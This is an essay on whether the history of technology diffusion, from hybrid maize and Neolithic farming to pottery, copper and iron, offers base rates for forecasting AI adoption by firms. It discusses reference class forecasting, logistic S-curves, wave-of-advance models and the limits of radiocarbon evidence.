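# Past technology diffusion as a base rate for forecasting AI adoption

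## What a base rate for technology adoption is

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among people, firms or places after its invention. Archaeologists have measured it for farming and pottery, and economists for seed, steam engines and electric motors. Its pace has varied widely. A base rate is a figure for how often, or how fast, something happened across a set of past cases, which forecasters call the reference class. Governments already consult forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) adoption when they set targets, so it matters whether the history of diffusion contains base rates that help to make those forecasts.

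To forecast what share of European firms will use AI in 2030, someone can reason from what the models can do, what they cost, and what might hold managers back. Or they can start with how quickly firms took up earlier technologies. It is easy to get this forecast badly wrong. The European Commission (2024) expected 17% of businesses to use AI by 2030 "under current trends", and firms passed that level the next year. *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (European Commission, 2026) forecasts 54.28% for the same date, against an official target of 75%. The trend had changed in between. The share of firms using AI hardly moved from 2021 to 2023, then rose by two thirds in a single year.

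### The outside view

The standard illustration of reasoning from past cases comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, each member privately estimated how long the rest of the work would take, with estimates ranging from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team a little below average. The team carried on anyway, and the book took eight years.

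Fox had given two forecasts of the same thing. His estimate of around two years took the inside view, which works from the details of the case at hand. His answer about other teams took the outside view, which starts from how similar cases turned out and then adjusts for what is special about this one. Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy in this episode a fluke and no evidence for the method. He argues only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

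In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) explained how far a forecast should move from the class average. The less accurately knowledge of the particular case predicts outcomes, the closer the forecast should stay to the average, however vivid the details. People tend instead to make extreme predictions from weak information. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) traced over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, because it anchors predictions on plans and scenarios. By that standard, detailed stories of AI spreading through every office and of AI stalling in the legal department are both inside views.

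Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a working procedure, reference class forecasting. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, gives three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Compile the distribution of their outcomes.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

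The reference class for a new railway is past railways, whose costs exceeded forecasts by 44.7% on average. A planner should expect a similar overrun unless there is good reason to think the new line is different. The British transport department and Treasury adopted this method for large transport projects in 2004, based on a study by Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi.

In 2006 it was hard to say how well the method forecast. Flyvbjerg could cite psychological experiments and strong evidence that ordinary cost forecasts were biased and had not improved in 70 years. But none of the several hundred transport forecasts that he and his colleagues had reviewed was a reference class forecast, so there was no track record to compare. He also concedes that the method may miss unprecedented outcomes, which some people expect from AI.

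### One case, many classes

Most of the difficulty is in the first step, choosing a reference class, because any case belongs to many classes at once and they give different rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it affect the main theories of probability, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. Many have treated it as a defect of frequentism in particular, the view that probabilities are frequencies. If Hájek is right, a forecaster cannot avoid the problem by switching to another of these theories.

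Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the trade-off with a publisher who wants to predict the sales of a new book. The class of all hardcover novels is large but very mixed. Books by the same author are a closer match, but there may be only a few, and the new book's sales could easily fall outside their range. They suggest that books on the same topic may be the best compromise.

For AI in firms, the reference class might be recent business software, machines that replaced labour, or general-purpose technologies such as steam and electricity, which most of the economy uses and which keep improving and prompt further inventions. General-purpose technologies seem the natural comparison for anyone who expects AI to be very important, but there are very few of them. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), which recommends Flyvbjerg's method, gives 20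 to 30 past projects as the usual minimum, and it would be hard to list 20 technologies on the scale of electricity. Some forecasts use a class of just one technology. The European Commission projected the share of firms using at least one of AI, cloud computing or data analytics by borrowing the speed of diffusion from its forecast for cloud computing.

A more awkward objection comes from Kahneman and Tversky, who founded the method. They listed some problems as essentially unique, with little or no useful record of similar cases, and one of their examples was a forecast of technology adoption, the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000. They also suggested a partial solution, which is to compare a different quantity. For example, the percentages by which two unrelated products went over budget are easier to compare than their development costs. Similarly, it makes little sense to compare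 the number of tractors in 1940 with the number of chatbot users today, but one can compare how many years each technology took to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual users.

### Five events that forecasts confuse

Before comparing how fast technologies spread, a forecaster has to decide what is spreading. "Adoption" can refer to several events, and hybrid maize (corn) has unusually good records for all of them. Breeders make hybrid seed by inbreeding separate lines of maize for several generations and then crossing them, which produces a more vigorous plant.

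- **Invention.** The geneticist G. H. Shull proposed crossing inbred lines in 1908, but the seed was too expensive to produce. In 1918 Donald Jones, at an experiment station in Connecticut, found a practical method, the double cross.
- **First appearance.** This is the earliest dated trace of a technology at a place. Connecticut had some commercial hybrid seed in 1920 and Iowa in 1924. The time from invention to first use in a given country or region is the adoption lag.
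- **Adoption share.** This is the percentage of people, firms or places that use the technology at all. For maize it is the share of farmers growing any hybrid seed.
- **Intensity of use.** This is how much the adopters use it. Almost no farmer sowed a whole crop with hybrids on the first try, as Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, points out.
- **Effect on output.** Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary maize. A state with half its maize land under hybrids would therefore have harvested some 7.5 to 10% more than without them.

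A correct forecast of when a technology will arrive can be useless for predicting when people will depend on it. Someone who predicted in 1920 that hybrid seed would reach Iowa within five years would have been right, but hybrids still covered only 6% of Iowa's maize land in 1935. By 1940 they covered 90%.

The seed breeder Henry A. Wallace wrote in a farm paper in 1925 that the revolution in maize would come within 10 or 15 years, and it did. Wallace was an insider who founded a hybrid seed company the following year, so his case shows that the inside view can work. But people remember his prediction because it came true, and nobody has counted the confident breeders who were wrong.

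Surveys of AI in firms mostly measure adoption share, so a company where one clerk translates emails with AI counts the same as a company that has reorganised production around it. The European Commission notes that the most common uses in manufacturing are still language and office tasks, with little integration into core production. Output can lag well behind both share and intensity, as it did with electricity in factories.

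### The S-curve

Plotted against time, an adoption share usually rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The common formula for this S-curve is the logistic:

p(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here p(t) is the share at time t. K is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens, and it need not be 100%. The midpoint t0 is the date when the share reaches half the ceiling and is growing fastest. The growth rate r sets how fast the share rises.

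Each year the share of users, p, grows by roughly r × p × (1 − p/K), where K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate. Growth is slow at the start because there are few users, and slow at the end because few potential users remain. With a ceiling of 100% and r equal to 1, the share goes from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% in successive years. With r equal to 0.5, the same rise takes eight years instead of four. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r years.

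The economist Zvi Griliches made this curve a standard tool with *Hybrid Corn* (1957), which fitted it to the percentage of maize land under hybrid seed in 31 US states. That percentage mixes adoption share with intensity, since it rises both when a farmer first tries hybrids and when an existing user plants more of them. Griliches dated the start of adoption in each state to the year hybrids reached 10% of their ceiling. Six of the states illustrate how much the curves differed, with the years from 10% to 90% calculated from r.

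| State | Start | Growth rate r | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| New York | 1939 | 0.36 | 12.2 | 95% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 94% |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 8.0 | 78% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 | 80% |

The cases in this reference class are about as similar as a forecaster could expect, because they all involve one technology in one country within a generation. Even so, the start dates are 12 years apart and the speeds differ by a factor of almost three. The average of all the states would have been a poor forecast for both Iowa and Georgia.

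Griliches found that the differences followed profit. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each growing region, and seed companies went first to the places with the most maize to sell to. That is why the business took off in the Midwestern Corn Belt even though the key invention came from Connecticut. When he grouped districts by the year they started, the correlation between that year and the density of maize land was −0.82. Few good hybrids for the South existed before the mid-1940s, so Georgia's late start isn't evidence that its farmers were slow to change.

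The speed of adoption depended on how much a farmer stood to gain. A 15 or 20% increase in yield adds much more grain on rich land than on poor land, and is worth more on a large field than a small one. Two measures, the yield before hybrids and the area of maize per farm, account for about two thirds of the variation in speed among the states. They also explain much of the variation in ceilings. In some marginal areas, a farmer grew just enough maize for the household, the draft animals and a cow, and had no use for more. I would be cautious about attributing these differences to profit alone because, as Griliches admits, poor maize land and poor people tended to go together, and the statistics cannot fully separate them.

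A forecaster in 1935 who knew each state's yields and farm sizes could still have estimated roughly where it would fall within the range. This is the third step of the method, done with measurements instead of intuition.

Griliches called his curves a "summary device", a little more sophisticated than an average, and warned that his numbers do not transfer to other technologies. Adopting hybrid seed was an unusually easy decision. In Kansas, it returned 300 to 1,000% on its extra cost. The curves also fit so well partly because officials had told state statisticians to smooth doubtful figures with a growth curve, although Griliches judged the effect small. He chose each ceiling by eye, trying values until the transformed data made a straight line, after most of the adoption had already happened. Even then, ceilings could change. He had put Louisiana's at 53%, but three years later he described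 the South as still heading for 70 to 80%.

Anyone forecasting AI has to pick a ceiling much earlier. The European Commission gives the share of EU firms using AI as 7.7% in 2021 and 20.0% in 2025, with 13.5% in 2024. Putting those figures into the logistic formula gives very different shares for 2030, depending on the ceiling and on where the growth rate comes from:

| Source of the growth rate | Ceiling | Firms using AI in 2030 |
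|---|---|---|
| AI, 2024 to 2025 | 100% | 73% |
| AI, 2024 to 2025 | 60% | 53% |
| AI, 2024 to 2025 | 40% | 39% |
| AI, 2021 to 2025 | 100% | 50% |
| Cloud computing, 2023 to 2025 | 100% | 36% |

The three curves that use AI's growth from 2024 to 2025 pass exactly through both data points, so those points cannot show which ceiling is right.

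## Measuring spread from dated remains: farming and pottery

Farming finished spreading across Europe thousands of years ago, so researchers don't have to guess where its adoption curve will flatten. But there are no surveys from the time, so archaeologists have used charred grain, animal bones and broken pots to work out front speeds, the distance per year by which the edge of a technology's range advances.

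### From charcoal to kilometres

Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman (2005), in *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe*, used a five-step procedure to measure how fast farming spread from the Near East.

1. **Date the earliest trace at each site.** Living things take in radioactive carbon-14 until they die, after which it decays at a known rate, so an older sample contains less of it. The team took the earliest date for farming at each of 735 sites. They used only dates with standard errors below 200 years, and preferred charcoal and bone to shell.
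2. **Calibrate.** The proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere has varied, so radiocarbon years differ from calendar years. Software corrects them against tree rings and other natural sequences of known age.
3. **Choose an origin.** They tried ten likely starting points in the Near East and measured the distance from each to every site, first in a straight line and then along routes without long sea voyages.
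4. **Fit a line.** If the front moved steadily, a plot of distance against date should be roughly straight.
5. **Read off the speed.** The slope of the line is the front speed in kilometres per year.

The points lay near a line, with correlations above 0.8 for the better origins, and the estimated speed was 0.6 to 1.3 km a year. Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza had found about 1 km a year in 1971 from only 53 sites. At that pace, farming took more than 3,000 years, or about 100 generations, to reach north-west Europe.

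Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from choices in the analysis. Predicting distance from date gave 0.71 km a year with straight-line distances, and predicting date from distance gave 1.04 with the same points. Each estimate had an error of about 0.05, far smaller than the gap between them. An ordinary regression treats all the scatter as error in one variable, but here both contain errors. The choice of origin mattered less, because every candidate gave much the same speed. Straight-line distances favoured a southern starting point, and land routes favoured a northern one, near Çayönü in south-east Turkey.

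Assuming a single origin may be too simple. *Multiple Sources of the European Neolithic* models another wave that crossed Eastern Europe about 1,500 years before the one from the Near East. (The Neolithic is the period of the first farmers, although archaeologists in Eastern Europe also use the word for hunter-gatherers with pottery.) If that is right, a Europe-wide regression with one origin measures the distance to some sites from the wrong place.

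### One kilometre a year, with exceptions

The physicist Joaquim Fort has since gathered such measurements from around the world. His *Tendencies in the Tempo of Prehistoric Agricultural Expansions* (2025) lists 20 expansions of farming or herding, 12 of which cover a continent or a large part of one.

| Expansion | Greatest distance (km) | Front speed (km a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Farming, Near East to Europe | 4,500 | 0.9–1.3 |
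| Farming, Iran to the Indus Valley | 2,800 | 0.6–1.3 |
| Near Eastern crops, India | 1,400 | 1.7–1.9 |
| Rice, East Asia | 3,000 | 0.7–1.3 |
| Bantu-speaking farmers, eastward | 1,300 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Bantu-speaking farmers, southward | 2,800 | 1.3–2.5 |
| Khoekhoe herders, south-west Africa | 1,600 | 1.2–3.6 |
| Saladoid-Barrancoid farmers, South America | 2,500 | 0.6–1.0 |
| Incised-Punctate farmers, South America | 1,700 | 1.1–2.7 |
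| Tupiguarani farmers, South America | 3,600 | 1.5–1.9 |
| Una farmers, South America | 1,800 | 0.7–0.9 |
| Rice, Japan | 1,300 | 1.6–2.5 |

Fort concludes that at this scale farming spread at about 1 km a year. That is fair as an order of magnitude, but seven of the twelve ranges exclude 1 km a year, and six of those lie above it. The midpoints run from 0.8 to 2.4 km a year, a factor of three, which is about how much the growth rate of hybrid maize differed between Iowa and New York. That is not much variation for expansions that involved different crops and animals on several continents over thousands of years. Someone who knew only that farmers had crossed a continent on foot could use this table to estimate the speed of another such expansion fairly well.

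The regularity does not hold at the scale of a region. Farming spread into the Alps at 0.09 to 0.14 km a year, across the central Balkans at 1.2 to 2.1, and along the western Mediterranean coast at 7.5 to 10.6. The coastal range has only 80% confidence, against 95% for most of the others. Within a period of about 2,500 years, much the same crops and animals spread some 80 times faster along that coast than into the Alps. The only other expansion as fast was also by sea. The Lapita people, who carried taro, pigs and fowl from near New Guinea to Samoa, advanced at more than 8 km a year, and Fort can give no upper limit.

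Fort attributes the Mediterranean speed to long moves. To advance that fast, farmers must have settled roughly 300 km from their parents each generation, compared with about 50 km inland. Fifty kilometres is a long day's walk. Reconstructions of early Polynesian boats reach about 19 km an hour, so 300 km is a voyage of about 15 hours. Either way, grown children could still visit their parents fairly easily. The idea is appealing but hard to test, and boats alone cannot explain the speed. Volcanic glass from Anatolia found at the early farming sites on Cyprus shows that people in the eastern Mediterranean had boats, yet farming apparently took about 2,300 years to cover the 1,500 km from Cyprus to southern Italy, or 0.65 km a year.

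Inland, the front slowed from about 1.6 km a year in the Balkans to almost nothing in northern Germany. *Space Competition and Time Delays in Human Range Expansions* follows the same corridor using a map built from 902 dates. Fort favours competition for space as the explanation, since hunter-gatherers lived more densely towards the north. Fort emphasises that the model has no adjustable parameters. However, it measures hunter-gatherer density relative to the maximum, which is at the far end of the corridor, and the front stops where density reaches that maximum. The final halt is therefore built into the model, and only the shape of the decline before it tests the idea. Other researchers blame the northern climate. Fort doubts that farmers had to wait for crops to adapt, because early settlers seem to have dropped the crops that did badly.

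Nobody has established a mechanism for the Alps. The growing season is short at altitude, and early Alpine farmers favoured the shores of large lakes, which make the local climate milder.

### Why walking farmers advance at about that speed

The usual explanation for the 1 km figure is the wave-of-advance model, which needs only a birth rate and a typical distance between parents' and children's homes. Let n be the number of farmers per square kilometre at distance x from the origin and time t. Their density changes for two reasons. Births exceed deaths until the land is full, and each generation moves some distance in a random direction. Written as an equation:

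∂n/∂t = D ∂²n/∂x² + a n (1 − n/N)

- **a** is the initial growth rate of the population, per year, while land is plentiful.
- **N** is the highest density of farmers that the land supports.
- **D** is the diffusion coefficient, in km² per year. It equals the average squared distance between a parent's home and a child's, divided by 4T.
- **T** is the generation time, the average age difference between parent and child.

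The second term on the right gives the same S-curve as hybrid maize, but for the number of farmers instead of the land planted with hybrids. The first term describes how farmers spread geographically.

At the leading edge there are few farmers, so n/N is close to zero and drops out. Now try a front that keeps its shape while moving at speed v, with a density of exp(−λ(x − vt)), where λ measures how steeply the density falls off ahead. Substituting this into the equation gives

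Dλ² − vλ + a = 0

This has a real solution for λ only if v² is at least 4aD. At any lower speed the density would swing below zero, and there cannot be a negative number of farmers. A population that starts from a small area settles at the lowest speed allowed:

v = 2√(aD)

The statistician Ronald Fisher found this result in 1937 while studying how an advantageous gene spreads. For farmers it is a little too fast, because it lets people migrate as soon as they are born. Children really stay with their parents for years before they settle elsewhere. Fort and Méndez (1999), in *Time-Delayed Theory of the Neolithic Transition in Europe*, allowed for this with extra terms in T. At the leading edge their equation becomes

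∂n/∂t + (T/2) ∂²n/∂t² = D ∂²n/∂x² + a n + (T/2) a ∂n/∂t

With the same trial front, the condition for a real λ is (1 − aT/2)²v² ≥ 4a(D − Tv²/2). Collecting the terms in v² turns this into (1 + aT/2)²v² ≥ 4aD, so the speed is

v = 2√(aD) / (1 + aT/2)

In Fort and Méndez's example, the population grows by 3% a year (a = 0.03), a generation lasts 25 years, and the average squared move is 1,700 km² per generation, or a typical move of about 41 km. D is then 1,700 / (4 × 25) = 17 km² a year. Without the delay, the front advances at 2√(0.03 × 17) = 1.43 km a year. The delay divides that by 1.375, giving 1.04 km a year, close to the 1.0 km a year that Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza measured.

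The agreement is a bit less impressive than it looks. Earlier work left out the 4 in the definition of D, which gives 2.86 km a year with the same figures. Nobody has measured the inputs for Neolithic Europe, so the growth rate comes from two populations that settled empty land, and the distances come from Ethiopian farmers and Aboriginal Australians. Using the plausible range for each input, Pinhasi and colleagues predicted 0.6 to 1.1 km a year. That range overlaps most of what they observed, but it would also overlap many other results.

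The formula helps explain why expansions on different continents had similar speeds. Speed depends on the square root of the growth rate times the diffusion coefficient, so doubling it takes roughly four times the growth rate or four times the diffusion coefficient. People who travel on foot and have pre-industrial families cannot change either number by that much. The base rate is stable because these cases share a mechanism, and it applies only where a technology spreads through the growth and movement of farming populations.

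### Migrants or imitators

Hunter-gatherers could also have copied their farming neighbours. Archaeologists call this cultural diffusion, as distinct from demic diffusion, in which a growing population moves and brings farming with it. For decades they argued over which had brought farming to Europe.

The speed at which farming spread cannot by itself show whether it spread through migration or copying. *Inference for population dynamics in the Neolithic period* (2013) points out that an estimate of front speed holds whatever process drove the front. Fort adds copying to the simple formula by replacing a with a + η/T, where η is the number of hunter-gatherers that each farmer brings into farming per generation. The dates from Europe are compatible with copying accounting for between 0% and 48% of the speed.

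According to *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C*, ancient DNA has confirmed that domesticated plants and animals reached Europe with a new population whose ancestry traces to north-western Anatolia. Fort estimates from genetic data that only 1 to 3% of early farmers had children with a hunter-gatherer, which would mean that hunter-gatherers copying farmers accounted for about 1 or 2% of the speed at which farming spread. That figure is probably too precise, because it comes from a simple simulation in which 38% of farmers stay put and the rest move exactly 50 km, and the two populations mixed more in some areas, including Britain. But the conclusion that farming arrived mostly with farmers looks secure.

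Cavalli-Sforza explains this by how people learn to farm. Farming takes years to master and changes a person's whole way of life, so few adults switch to it, while children who grow up on a farm learn it anyway. Farming therefore spreads only as fast as those children grow up and move out. A skill that adults can learn from their neighbours can spread without that delay. The one herding expansion for which Fort has an estimate, that of the Khoekhoe, fits this pattern loosely. Herding is probably easier to learn than growing crops, and copying may account for anything from 3 to 68% of the expansion's speed.

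Copying is not always faster. Fort's *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition* (2015) classified European regions by how fast farming spread through them, and found that the spread was, or may have been, mainly demic (driven by the movement of farmers) in the fast ones. Fort thinks copying may have dominated in some of the slow regions, such as the Alps and northern Europe. Hunter-gatherers who took up farming there may have moved shorter distances than people born into farming, which would have slowed the spread.

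### Pots that outran the farmers

Pottery is the standard example of rapid cultural diffusion. In *The transmission of pottery technology among prehistoric European hunter-gatherers*, Dolbunova, Lucquin and colleagues (2023) examined remains of 1,226 vessels from 156 sites on the plains between the Caspian and the Baltic, where people hunted, fished and gathered and did little or no farming. Pottery appeared north of the Caspian shortly before 5900 BC and then spread more than 3,000 km in three or four centuries. They estimate that its front advanced 6 to 10 km a year, several times the speed of farming.

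They argue that knowledge of pottery passed mainly from one community to the next. Part of their evidence is that pottery spread much faster than any inland migration of farmers. Speed alone would be weak evidence, because farmers moved just as fast by boat along the western Mediterranean, and most of the pottery sites are near large rivers or their tributaries, where people could also have travelled by boat.

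The pots themselves are better evidence. The team recorded 162 features of their shape, decoration and manufacture. Pots from sites within about 250 to 500 km of each other tended to be alike, and beyond 500 to 700 km they were less alike than average. When the team drew family trees of the styles, the branches kept merging, as expected if potters borrowed from several neighbours instead of inheriting a single tradition. Some people must still have moved. The team suggests that women may have made the pots and taken the craft with them when they married into other groups.

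Pottery was also easy to take up because clay was widely available and a household could teach the skill. No particular economic need seems to have driven adoption. About half the samples had traces of fish or other aquatic food, but people also cooked game and plants in their pots, and they had eaten all these foods long before they had pottery.

The speed estimate comes from a regression on seven sites with good enough dates, a much smaller sample than the 156 sites and 1,226 vessels behind the findings about style and cooking. Trying other starting points in Siberia and Central Asia barely changed the estimate, which is reassuring, but seven sites is still a small sample.

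An earlier estimate for roughly the same region was far lower. In *Modelling the Neolithic dispersal in northern Eurasia*, Dolukhanov and Shukurov calculated 1.6 km a year by dividing 2,500 km by the 1,600 years between the earliest and latest groups of pottery-making sites. Most of the difference comes from the starting date, because their oldest group dates from about 6900 BC, a thousand years before the date that Dolbunova and colleagues use for the Caspian. They also dated the peak of each culture rather than the arrival of the first pots, which would have been more relevant.

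Across Eurasia as a whole, pottery spread at an average of 0.2 to 1.2 km a year. A forecaster who used pottery as the reference class could defend a rate of 0.2 or 10 km a year, depending on which part of its spread seemed most relevant.

### Errors in the dates and gaps in the ground

The new date for the first Caspian pottery depends on avoiding the reservoir effect. Rivers, lakes and seas contain old carbon, which fish absorb. When people cooked fish in a pot, the burnt crust inside took up this carbon, so dating the crust usually gives an age greater than the pot's. Dolbunova and colleagues therefore relied on land-based samples of bone and charcoal found right beside the pottery.

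Wood causes a similar problem because the inner rings of a large tree stop taking in carbon long before anyone fells it, so charcoal from the middle can be centuries older than the fire. This makes a big difference on the western Mediterranean coast, where Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza first estimated a spread of 2.1 km a year, a figure they called probably unreliable. After the archaeologist João Zilhão removed doubtful samples, the dates of the first farms from central Italy to Portugal were statistically indistinguishable. Later work with better samples produced the current figure of about 9 km a year.

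Radiocarbon dates have wider errors than laboratories report, even when the samples are good. Dolukhanov and Shukurov tested this at a lake village near Smolensk, where each house stood on piles that its builders had presumably cut in a single season. The dates for those piles should have been practically identical, but they had a typical scatter of 127 years. For early farming sites in central Europe, they estimated a real error of at least 100 years, compared with published errors of 40 to 70.

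Radiocarbon dates with errors that large cannot show how fast a rapid spread was. The first farmers of central Europe, the Linear Pottery culture, occupied a region about 1,500 km across. Of 47 dates for the culture, 40 were compatible with a single moment. Dolukhanov and Shukurov could conclude only that it had spread at about 4 km a year or more. The dates would have looked much the same at 40 km a year. Other estimates for this culture range from 0.8 km a year, with an error nearly as large as the estimate, to 5.6 km a year. Hybrid maize took off in Georgia 12 years after Iowa, but an archaeologist with only radiocarbon dates would conclude that both states adopted it at the same time.

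Excavation also introduces error, because the earliest trace found is usually later than the first use. At Rakushechny Yar, on the lower Don, the pots that Dolbunova and colleagues sampled are several centuries younger than their model's date for the arrival of pottery. If this delay were the same everywhere, the slope of the line would not change. But where archaeologists have dug less at the far end of a route, the delay there will tend to be longer, and the spread will look slower than it was.

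Researchers also have to decide which sites to include. To measure the Bantu expansion, Isern and Fort started with 64 usable dates and kept 31, discarding sites that were too late or clearly later than their neighbours. The correlation rose from 0.65 to about 0.85. Excluding these sites is sound because a farm founded late doesn't show when farming first arrived. But it also makes the remaining dates fit a line more closely, so the higher correlation is not independent evidence that the front advanced at a steady speed.

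Statistical methods cannot recover evidence that has rotted away. Fired clay lasts almost indefinitely, but most baskets, skins and wooden tools decay, and a new way of hunting or sharing food might leave no remains. The reference class therefore consists of technologies that left durable remains. Like modern datasets, it also contains very few technologies that people tried and gave up.

### Why kilometres do not convert into shares

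Despite these problems, the order in which places adopted a technology is fairly reliable. Farming reached Greece long before Denmark, and the gap is much larger than any plausible dating error. For neighbouring sites that adopted farming a century apart, the dates are too imprecise to show which came first.

Dated remains also show long pauses. Lapita voyagers or their descendants stopped around Samoa for about 1,500 years before anyone went on to Hawaii and New Zealand, possibly because they first needed boats that could sail against the wind. Farming took 1,500 to 2,000 years to spread from central to western Anatolia, and later halted for about a thousand years at the edge of central Europe's fertile loess soils. Shorter pauses are more doubtful. Two researchers who mapped where farming stalled both include central Anatolia, western Greece, the middle Danube and the north European plain,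 but only one also shows it slowing in Portugal, eastern Spain, southern France and northern Italy.

Large differences in speed are also reliable. Farming spread far faster along the western Mediterranean than in the Alps, and pottery probably spread several times faster than inland farming. Smaller differences, such as 1.0 versus 1.3 km a year, can result from using a different regression.

These measurements don't give an adoption share. A front speed measures how fast first appearances spread, and a site counts as soon as it has one reliable trace of farming, whether its people lived on grain or grew a little to add to what they gathered. Surveys of firms mostly ignore intensity of use too, but they count the firms that don't use AI, so they can give an adoption share.

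In the wave-of-advance model, the missing share cannot be calculated from the speed of the front. The speed depends on the growth rate, a, multiplied by D, while the time farmers take to fill a place after they arrive depends mainly on a. In Fort and Méndez's example, leaving the generation delay aside, farmers would take roughly 150 years to go from 10% to 90% of their maximum density locally. If a were doubled and D halved, the front would still advance at 1.43 km a year, but the local takeover would last only about 75 years. An archaeologist would need to know the width of the front as well as its speed to tell these cases apart, but the earliest date at each site contains no information about width.

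The conversion fails even earlier for firms, because distance rarely holds them back. A new chatbot can become available in Lisbon and Tallinn on the same afternoon. Its front speed would then be thousands of kilometres a day, even though hardly any firm in either city had used it.

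## Copper, iron and the potter's wheel: known long before they were widely used

Around 4500 BC, someone in Denmark owned a copper adze made of metal from the Balkans, more than 1,700 km away. Nobody in southern Scandinavia seems to have melted copper until the following millennium. A map of earliest finds would show copper in Denmark from the date of the adze, even though people there could not make it and probably saw very little of it. Iron and the potter's wheel also appeared before they were in common use, in some cases by many centuries.

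### Copper objects before copper workers

Around 5000 BC, people in south-east Europe began to smelt copper, heating the ore with charcoal to extract the metal. The oldest known slag, the stony waste from smelting, comes from Belovode, a settlement in Serbia.

Copper reached Central Europe in three stages. Finished objects arrived from about 4500 BC, mostly rings, beads and awls with a few adzes and axes, made of metal from Serbia or Bulgaria. Archaeologists find them in graves, hoards and houses and as single finds, which suggests that people had no settled use for copper. Many of the objects copied existing bone or stone shapes. The first slag appears towards 4000 BC, at two sites in Austria.

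Copper imports then increased and came from closer by, in Slovakia. Crucibles with traces of metal show that more people in Central Europe were melting copper. They had presumably trained with experienced metalworkers, who were easier to reach now that Slovakia had a copper industry. Regular copper working began only around 3800 to 3700 BC. In this last stage, smiths used copper from the Alps and made their own regional types of object, and people put some of these, such as spiral armlets, only in graves. Regular working in Central Europe began 1,200 or 1,300 years after the first smelting in Serbia, and copper objects had been present in Central Europe for the last 700 or 800 of those years.

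Copper may have been slow to spread partly because it was not very useful at first. Pare (2025) points out in *Iron and the Iron Age* that stone axes of the time were harder than copper ones and held a sharper edge. People first valued copper because it was new, exotic and attractive, and efficient copper tools came considerably later. Griliches could explain much of the speed at which hybrid maize spread by what farmers stood to gain, but the first copper axes offered no such gain.

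The spread of copper also stopped for centuries at certain boundaries. In the first half of the fifth millennium BC, one such boundary ran through Transdanubia, in western Hungary, and divided the Lengyel culture, a group of farming communities that made similar pottery and built similar enclosures. The south-eastern communities used copper, while the north-western ones hardly did. Yet archaeologists have found a copper awl, an earring and two bracelets in the north-west, so some people there had seen the metal. One interpretation is that they chose not to use it.

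Some independent evidence supports this. The south-eastern settlements were large, with one covering at least 25 hectares, and their people prized exotic materials in general, including seashells and obsidian. The small north-western settlements show little sign of this. Copper crossed the boundary after about 4500 BC, when the large settlements had broken up and life on the two sides had become more alike. By then smiths were making heavy copper axes, and fine axes of any material had become a mark of status for men, so the north-western communities now wanted copper.

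Still, four small objects show only that people in the north-west knew the metal. They may not have known how to smelt it, and may have had few chances to learn, because their trade routes ran mainly north, away from the copper users. Much of the south-eastern copper also comes from large cemeteries, and archaeologists have found no such cemeteries in the north-west. If people there owned copper but did not bury it with their dead, archaeologists could have missed much of it.

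### A thousand years next door to farmers

Farming similarly stopped for a thousand years at the northern edge of the loess soils. The foragers beyond that edge had been acquiring stone adzes from farmers since before 5000 BC, but farming did not cross the boundary until about 4100 BC.

Changes in farming itself probably explain its eventual spread across the boundary better than population growth does. Estimated density in the region rose from 0.8 or 0.9 people per square kilometre before 4000 BC to 1.3 afterwards, but most of that growth came centuries after farming began. The earliest farmers' cereals grew well on loess and less well on the patchy glacial soils to the north. By the late fifth millennium BC, farmers south of the boundary were growing hardier barley and wheat on poorer land, and probably clearing some of it by burning the forest. The ash fertilises the soil, and its dark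 colour warms the ground. This kind of farming also needs less attention through the year, so a family could plant a plot and carry on fishing. Trade across the boundary had increased at about the same time, which would have given the foragers more chances to see how it was done.

Even then, farming supplied only part of the diet. Cereals were unimportant until sometime between 4000 and 3500 BC, and residues in pots show that people kept eating fish.

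Many archaeologists think these first northern farmers were local foragers who took up farming, while others, partly on genetic evidence, think they moved in from the south. If migrants brought farming, the thousand-year halt mostly shows where farmers were willing to settle, and is much weaker evidence that foragers had refused to farm.

### Iron as a luxury

Iron ore is far more common than the ores needed for bronze, an alloy of copper and tin. By weight, the Earth's crust contains over 900 times as much iron as copper, and about 24,000 times as much iron as tin. But metallic iron rarely occurs in nature except in meteorites, and ancient furnaces were not hot enough to melt it. They produced a bloom, a spongy lump of iron mixed with slag, which a smith had to reheat and hammer repeatedly before it was usable.

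The earliest iron objects in the Near East were made of meteoritic iron, which laboratories can usually identify by its high nickel content. Egyptians were making beads from it between about 3400 and 3100 BC, and most of the iron objects from before 2000 BC that have been well analysed in recent years are also meteoritic. The iron dagger in Tutankhamun's tomb, from the 14th century BC, is meteoritic too. If these objects were counted as iron use, the count would include people who lived more than a thousand years before anyone smelted iron.

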